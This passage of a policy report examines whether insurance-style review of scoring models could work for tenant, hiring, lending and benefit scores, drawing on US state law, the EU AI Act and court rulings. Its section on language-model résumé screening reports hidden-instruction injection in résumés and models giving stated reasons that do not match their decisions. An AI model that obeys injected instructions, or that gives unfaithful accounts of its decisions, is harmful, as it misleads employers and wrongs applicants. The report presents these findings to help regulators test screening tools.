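State laws like these may not last. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Colorado and California still plan to begin on January 1.

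The order lists state laws that the proposed federal legislation should leave alone, including those on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. So a state could probably keep regulating the scores its benefits agencies use. Insurance isn't on the list, but the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields state insurance laws from general federal ones. Unless Congress removes that protection, Colorado's insurance statute is safer than its general AI law. In that case, a state might still be able to supervise an insurer's use of a score but no longer a landlord's use of the same score.

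### Europe's ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some scores. The ban applies to AI systems that evaluate people over time, based on their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behavior, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a car insurer may raise a driver's premium because a telematics device recorded speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. The guidelines also say that a life insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to set premiums or refuse coverage. A welfare agency may use data relevant to a benefit to look for fraud, but not a spouse's nationality or someone's behavior on social media. The guidelines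 show how the Commission interprets the law, but a Commission official told reporters they are not binding, according to a report in ThePrint.

Under this standard, the Commission first asks whether the bank data have anything to do with life insurance, whereas a regulator applying the usual rate standard in American insurance law would ask whether the data predicted deaths. The American credit-based insurance score would be a hard case for the Commission because it uses information from one part of life in another.

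Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if it uses relevant financial information and follows consumer law. Under a separate EU directive, lenders must rely on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use data from social networks. This is somewhat like California's closed list of rating factors, but the directive's categories are much broader and no rule limits their weights.

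The ban also reverses the usual burden of proof. If an authority investigates, the companies that built and used the system have to show that their data were relevant and the treatment was justified. In New York City, by contrast, an official would first have to find out that the employer had a scoring tool.

### Europe's high-risk category

The AI Act sets a longer list of duties for scores that remain legal. Its high-risk category includes hiring tools, tools that decide eligibility for essential public benefits, credit scores, and models that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include car or home insurance, and tenant screening has no category of its own.

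A company that builds a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. For most of these scores, the company will confirm its own compliance. Authorities can demand the documents later and order a system off the market, but the law doesn't require their approval first. In insurance terms, this is closer to a no-filing state than to a prior-approval state.

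These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to governments being slow to set up national authorities. The amendment did not postpone the ban on social scoring.

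The same amendment lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. This permission used to cover only the builders of high-risk systems, but now also covers the companies that use them and the builders and users of other AI systems. A European lender could therefore test a score with people's actual ethnicity if it had the data, while Colorado's draft for life insurers relies on guesses from names and addresses.

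### Two European rulings on credit scores

European courts have also applied data protection law to the companies that produce scores. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

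SCHUFA therefore needs a legal basis for scoring people this way, and those people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The insurance regulators' vendor plan would give American customers no such rights against the firm that scored them. However, the ruling has a limit similar to California's, because the agency doesn't count as making the decision if a loan officer gives the score little weight.

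The second case began in Austria, when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Giving her the formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome.

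An explanation like that could have told Ruth that paying down her cards wouldn't lower her premium.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that the company must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An independent body can therefore inspect the model, but only one complaint at a time, and it decides what to tell the person without assessing whether the model is accurate for everyone else.

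### Powers that other regulators lack

No state gives its insurance regulator every power in this table, and some states give only a few. The last column lists the nearest equivalent to each power for scores used in lending, hiring, renting and benefits.

| Power | Where insurance regulators have it | Nearest equivalent for other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the factors, weights and evidence routinely | Most states, through rate filings | None; officials must ask |
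| Reject a score before companies use it | Prior-approval states | Credit scores for many mortgages |
| Require differences in treatment to match a measured outcome | Most states, using expected losses | Hiring tools, once someone shows a gap between groups |
| Limit the weight of a permitted factor | California; Maryland, for credit | The EU's ban on disproportionate treatment |
| Refuse a score that its vendor won't explain | States that can reject unsupported rates | EU authorities and courts, in individual cases |
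| Order refunds | Some states, such as Florida | Damages or a settlement, usually after a lawsuit |

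## Which insurance procedures would work for other scores

The powers in that table depend on conditions that insurance mostly meets but other fields meet only partly. Even with all of those powers, a state labor or housing department could still be unable to review scores the way an insurance commissioner does.

| Condition | Why it matters in insurance | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| A license that the state can withhold | An insurer that defies the regulator can lose its business | Many lenders need a license, but employers and most landlords don't |
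| An agreed and measurable outcome | Reviewers can compare prices with claims | Loan default is fairly clear; good job performance is not |
| A fixed model version | The model the state reviewed is the one that sets prices | A vendor may update or replace a general-purpose model at any time |
| Expert reviewers | States that lack them can use the NAIC's team | Few agencies have a similar team |
| Few enough filers | The NAIC's team can concentrate on 20 large groups and the main vendors | There are millions of employers and landlords, but far fewer vendors |
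| A legal standard | Price differences have to match expected costs | No general rule requires a tenant score to predict whether people pay rent |

Legislators could create several of these conditions by licensing the companies that sell scores, writing a standard, and funding reviewers with fees from the vendors. A benefits agency doesn't need a licensing law, because it can refuse to buy a score. The outcome is harder to supply, because in some fields the information a reviewer needs never exists.

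### Why a rejection differs from a surcharge

An insurer that charges a driver 40 percent more still has her as a customer, and if drivers like her turn out to have few claims, it can use their records to help correct the surcharge. If she switches to a competitor, that company will see her claims, because she has to buy insurance somewhere. But a landlord who rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have paid the rent, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

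Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for data that record outcomes only for people chosen by an earlier decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives two commercial examples. Upstart, which builds lending models, has default data only for people who received loans. HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, trains its models on people the employer has already hired. Neither company can use those data to measure how well its model works for everyone it scores.

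Lending is a partial exception. A lender that approves a risky borrower at a higher interest rate will see whether the borrower repays, much as an insurer sees claims. An insurance surcharge is unlikely to cause an accident, but Wang and colleagues point out that a higher interest rate can itself make repayment less likely, so the lender may cause some of the defaults that seem to confirm its score.

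When people are rejected based on a score, the penalty is also no longer proportional to the risk. Under the usual rate standard, a driver who costs 10 percent more to insure pays about 10 percent more. If a landlord rejects everyone who scores below 60, an applicant with 59 loses the apartment even though she is barely riskier than one with 60. A rule that differences in treatment must match differences in cost is hard to apply when the landlord can only accept or reject an applicant.

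A public benefits agency that investigates only the claims its fraud score flags won't learn whether the other claims are fraudulent. It can find out by investigating a random sample of them, without denying anyone a benefit. Michigan's unemployment agency had an error rate of 93 percent in its fraud accusations, which it could have discovered by carefully checking 100 of them.

### A tenant-screening score

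Suppose a company sells landlords a score from 0 to 100, computed from an applicant's credit record, income, rental history and past eviction cases. Landlords reject anyone below 60. Of 10,000 applicants, they accept 7,000 and reject 3,000.

The vendor of a tenant-screening score would have to file it, because a landlord with six apartments doesn't know the formula. The filing should also include the cutoff. If landlords raised it from 60 to 70, they might reject another 2,000 people even though the formula hadn't changed, so evidence that supports using the score at one cutoff would not necessarily support using it at another.

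Bans on particular factors would be easy to apply to other scores. A state could forbid a tenant-screening vendor to count eviction cases that the tenant won, and a reviewer could check compliance by reading the list of factors, without evaluating any statistics.

California limits a factor's weight based on how far it moves prices, so the limit would need a different measure for scores used to accept or reject people. Suppose applicants need a score of 60, and an eviction case deducts 15 points. The deduction changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score between 60 and 74. If 900 of the 3,000 rejected applicants would have scored in that range without the deduction, the factor determines 30 percent of the rejections. With a different group of applicants, the same deduction might change only 100 decisions. A cap should therefore limit how many decisions change when the vendor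 removes the factor, not how many points the factor is worth.

### What the accepted tenants can't show

Of the 7,000 accepted tenants, 490 (7 percent) default, meaning they fall at least two months behind on rent. The vendor offers this low rate as proof that the score works, but the rate doesn't show how many of the people landlords turned away would have defaulted.

| | If 12% of the rejected would have defaulted | If 25% would have |
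|---|---|---|
| Defaults avoided | 360 | 750 |
| Reliable tenants rejected | 2,640 | 2,250 |
| Reliable tenants rejected per default avoided | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Default rate if landlords had accepted everyone | 8.5% | 12.4% |

A legislature might tolerate three mistaken rejections for each default avoided but not seven. It can't tell from the vendor's data which ratio is closer to the truth, or even rule out a default rate of 7 percent among rejected applicants, which would make the score useless.

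The vendor could try to estimate the missing outcomes from accepted tenants with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions under which such estimates are valid. Among applicants with the same recorded traits, acceptance must be unrelated to whether they would pay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance. A landlord who also relies on a personal impression may violate the first assumption. A strict cutoff violates the second, since no applicant scoring below 60 gets an apartment.

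A reviewer could instead require the vendor to arrange for landlords to accept a random sample of low-scoring applicants. If they accepted 300 of the 3,000, about 36 would default at a true rate of 12 percent and about 75 at a rate of 25 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals would be roughly 8 to 16 percent and 20 to 30 percent, so the test would distinguish the two rates.

Landlords would expect 21 defaults among 300 ordinary tenants, and the test would add between 15 and 54 more. The vendor could guarantee the rent of the tenants in the test, but in a tight housing market each of the 300 would still take an apartment from someone with a higher score. The reviewer could make the test smaller by concentrating on the scores where the answer matters most. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops a method for this that ranks groups by how much uncertainty each new outcome would remove relative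 to its cost.

Reviewers could also compare strict and lenient landlords. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, describes earlier work that used differences between human decision-makers in this way. Suppose another set of landlords accepts 9,000 of 10,000 similar applicants, and 7.8 percent of them default. If those landlords accept everyone the stricter ones would, the additional 2,000 tenants account for the additional defaults:

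(9,000 × 0.078 − 7,000 × 0.07) ÷ 2,000 = 0.106

or 10.6 percent. This costs nothing extra, but it depends on the two sets of applicants being alike and reveals nothing about the 1,000 people whom both would reject.

Vendors have little reason to run such tests voluntarily, since the results could hurt sales. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence before selling new drugs in the United States. For tenant scores, the power to refuse approval may likewise be most useful for getting evidence that no one would otherwise collect.

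### Testing the tenant score across groups

Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and landlords accept 3,800 (76 percent) from A and 3,200 (64 percent) from B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that comparing acceptance rates doesn't depend on outcomes, so a regulator could do it as soon as landlords began using the score. The regulator would still need to know or infer each applicant's group.

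Establishing whether the score is equally accurate for both groups is much harder. Suppose 7 percent of accepted tenants default in each group, but 25 percent of the rejected applicants in A and 10 percent of those in B would have defaulted. Landlords would then have turned away 20 percent of the reliable applicants in A and 35 percent of those in B. The accepted tenants' records would not reveal this difference. Accepting some of the rejected applicants at random could reveal it, and 150 from each group would probably be enough to detect a difference this large.

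### Reaching the vendor and telling the applicant

An insurance regulator can pressure a vendor by threatening to bar insurers from using its score. A state has less leverage over landlords who need no license. *AI-Enabled Underwriting Brings New Challenges for Life Insurance* (Filabi and Duffy, 2021) proposes national standards for insurers' AI systems, certification that each system was built to those standards, and periodic audits of its results. For tenant scores, certification could substitute for licensing landlords. Legislators would have to ban landlords from using uncertified scores, and someone would have to enforce the ban, but the state would need to examine only the vendors closely.

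Notices would have to arrive earlier than they do in insurance. Ruth's insurer could lower her premium and refund the difference, but a landlord can't hand over an apartment that someone else has rented. An applicant should therefore hear about a damaging record before the landlord makes a final decision, and have perhaps two days to respond.

The notice could also be more useful than Ruth's list of four reasons. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, suggested letting people see how hypothetical changes to their credit history would affect their scores. An applicant with a score of 52 could learn that removing someone else's eviction case from her record would raise her score to 67, above the cutoff, so she would know which correction to demand first.

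### A language model that ranks job applicants

An employer can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to compare 500 résumés with a job description and choose 20 people to interview. No one can file a complete list of the factors, because anything in a résumé could affect the choice. Some parts of an insurance model review are therefore useless for this kind of system, while others become more important.

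| Item in an insurance review | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Variables, coefficients and p-values | No useful equivalent |
| Data sources | The employer can list what it gives the model, but may not know what the developer trained it on |
| Rational explanation | The employer can explain its criteria, but can't rely on the model's stated reasons |
| Sample customers who differ in one respect | Still works, as pairs of résumés, and becomes the main test |
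| Comparison with later outcomes | Still works for people the employer hires |
| Version number | Must also cover the instructions, the form of the answer and any later processing |
| Effect of a new version | The employer can run both versions on the same applicants |

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés, without needing anyone's job record. From 186 job descriptions, they generated résumés that met the stated requirements, then made weaker versions by removing up to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding up to three preferred ones. They counted how often each model chose the better-qualified candidate.

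When two résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose correctly 98 or 99 percent of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 87 or 93 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini only 50 or 59 percent. Most models erred mainly by refusing to choose. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, so the method is more useful to regulators than the scores.

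The method checks whether a model follows the job description, not whether it finds people who will do the job well. If an employer asks for a degree that the work doesn't require, a model could get a perfect score by favoring people with the degree. The employer would still need separate evidence that its criteria are relevant to doing the job well.

Pairs of résumés can also reveal the effect of a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini had no significant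 gap.

A regulator who tested the 2023 model and let the vendor upgrade it without retesting would therefore have the wrong result on file, possibly one showing bias in the opposite direction. The average gap can also understate how often the name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent, but most of these differences offset each other, leaving a gap of 3 points. A reviewer should ask for both numbers, since an applicant who loses an interview because of her name is not helped when another applicant gains one for the same reason.

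A reviewer should test the right version of the model in the full configuration the employer uses. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, asking for judgments in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of presentation affected which one they chose. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias connected with names, unlike Gao and colleagues, who used other models, profiles and instructions. An employer can't assume that either result applies to its own system.

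Roy and colleagues also found that the models' decisions often did not match their stated reasons. Castleman and colleagues saw a similar problem in explanations that cited "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting. An employer that copied such a reason into a rejection notice would give the applicant a false explanation, as some of Washington's insurers did.

Job applicants can also manipulate a language model by hiding instructions to it in their résumés. Rating plans are not open to this kind of manipulation, because a driver can't add a request for a lower premium to her claims record. Roy and colleagues found that clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions could reduce the success rate of hidden instructions from about 96 percent to below 6 percent, although the protection varied among models. Reviewers should include résumés with hidden instructions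 among their test cases.

An employer that can't keep a model fixed can at least test each new version before switching. For example, it could run the old and new versions on the same 500 applicants. If 8 of the top 20 change, the update would change 40 percent of the interview list, which is a good reason to repeat the paired tests before adopting it.

### Proposals to license scores

Citron and Pasquale proposed licensing and audits for scores used in fields such as employment, insurance and health care. Private organizations licensed by federal agencies would issue the licenses, and the public could comment on whether to allow sensitive kinds of data. The Federal Trade Commission would have access to scoring companies' data, source code and programmers' notes, and would run hypothetical cases through their systems. The use of hypothetical cases has held up best because it still works for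 language models, whereas a reviewer could learn little from source code about why a model ranked one applicant above another.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) calls for a federal agency that would approve certain complex algorithms only after their developers showed them to be safe and effective for a particular use. Its sample standard for hiring tools would require 95 percent confidence that the applicants a tool favors don't underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. The agency could apply this standard without data on job performance, but a lottery would also pass, given enough applicants. The paper's sample standard for self-driving cars uses deaths and injuries per mile, which are the outcomes people want to avoid. To test effectiveness, a hiring standard would need a comparable measure of outcomes.

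Tutt preferred one federal agency to state regulators, who he thought would produce rules that varied from state to state and be less able to attract experts. Insurance regulation only partly supports his view. States share the NAIC's reviewers, but some still catch errors in rating plans that others miss.

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making high-risk AI unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Regulators might start with systems that affect more than a million people, and license fees could pay for the review. Fifty vendors paying about $72,000 a year each could fund a team the size of the one California wanted for telematics.

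Malgieri and Pasquale concede that size is an imperfect guide, since a start-up that scores students could do serious harm. A licensing agency would also have to specify whose outcomes count as evidence of accuracy. If it allowed evidence about accepted tenants alone, the vendor of the tenant score could meet the accuracy requirement by citing the 7 percent default rate.

Wang and colleagues are more skeptical of using machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their future. They reviewed eight such uses and found evidence of the same seven flaws in each. One flaw is that developers often predict something easier to measure than what they care about. An employer might use sales, length of employment or client ratings to represent job performance, and miss whether someone helps colleagues. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called such systems presumptively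 illegitimate and argued that developers who can't justify them shouldn't be allowed to proceed. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they make a more practical argument, that these systems fail on their own terms.

Some of these objections don't apply to auto insurance. Claim costs are close to what an insurer cares about, the insurer observes them for all its customers, and a weak prediction leads to a higher price rather than exclusion. Tenant and hiring scores usually have none of these advantages. Putting the burden of proof on developers is therefore easier to justify when a score excludes people than when it changes what they pay.

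A reviewer could also question the purpose of a score before examining its formula. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest asking whether the prediction is a legitimate task and whether the data suit it. For the tenant score, a reviewer might ask whether "default" should include someone who withheld rent because the heating was broken.

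### Slow reviews and empty ones

Prior review could keep useful systems from people who need them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delays could slow progress across the economy and would favor large companies, which can pay lawyers and withstand long waits. Many of its examples are medical or scientific, such as reading scans and discovering drugs. Delaying a hiring score should do less harm, because the employer can keep hiring without it.

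A regulator who delays a better system leaves decisions to people who have biases of their own. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which applicants with white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a callback. That gap is larger than the gap, in either direction, for most of the newer models they tested.

Temporary approval would reduce the delay. Landlords could use the tenant score for a year while the vendor ran the random-acceptance test, and the approval would lapse if the vendor didn't deliver the results. The regulator could also restrict early use, much as Tutt suggested approving a self-driving system only for highways. A small vendor might still struggle to pay for the test, so the state could share the cost or let several vendors pool their data.

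Approval can make a bad score look respectable. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" that distracts from existing enforcement and creates opportunities for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Insurance regulators already face this danger, since a company's governance records can look sound while its rating plan is badly flawed.

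One safeguard is to keep approval from blocking lawsuits. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its hiring software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If a license had protected Workday from such claims, applicants could have had less protection than they have now. The regulator should also publish enough of its test results for outsiders to see what it checked.

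### Ratings for each procedure

These ratings apply to scores that help decide whether to accept or reject someone. Loans priced according to risk are closer to insurance.

| Insurance procedure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on named factors | Transferable | A reviewer needs only the list of factors, though a language model has no complete list |
| Limits on a factor's weight | Transferable with changes | The limit should apply to the number of decisions a factor changes, not to points or prices |
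| Bans on a purpose, such as price optimization | Transferable with changes | A rule could restrict a score to the outcome it was tested for, but officials would have to investigate how companies use it |
| Filing of factors, weights and evidence | Transferable with changes | Vendors should file, because most landlords and employers can't explain the score |
| Prior approval | Transferable with changes | It suits widely used scores from vendors, with temporary approval while they collect missing outcomes |
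| Matching differences in treatment to expected costs | Unsuitable | Rejection can't be proportional to a small difference in risk |
| Review of individual coefficients | Transferable with changes | It works for simple formulas but not for language models |
| Sample cases that differ in one respect | Transferable | Reviewers can create the cases and don't need outcomes |
| Validation against later results | Transferable with changes | Someone must collect outcomes for people whom the score would normally exclude |
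| Comparison of results across groups | Transferable | Acceptance rates are observable, although the regulator needs data on group membership |
| Tests of whether risk explains a gap between groups | Transferable with changes | Data on accepted people alone can give the wrong answer |
| Review of new model versions | Transferable with changes | Changes to instructions and settings can matter as much as changes to the model |
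| Pressure on vendors through their customers | Transferable with changes | Most users have no license to lose, so a law must forbid them to use unapproved scores |
| Examination of company controls | Transferable with changes | It is practical for vendors and large employers, but can't replace tests of the score |
| Notices and correction of records | Transferable with changes | People need them before the final decision |
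| Hardship exceptions | Transferable | A landlord or employer can consider an illness or job loss without outcome data |
| Recalculation and refunds | Unsuitable | A refund can't restore a job or apartment that has gone to someone else |
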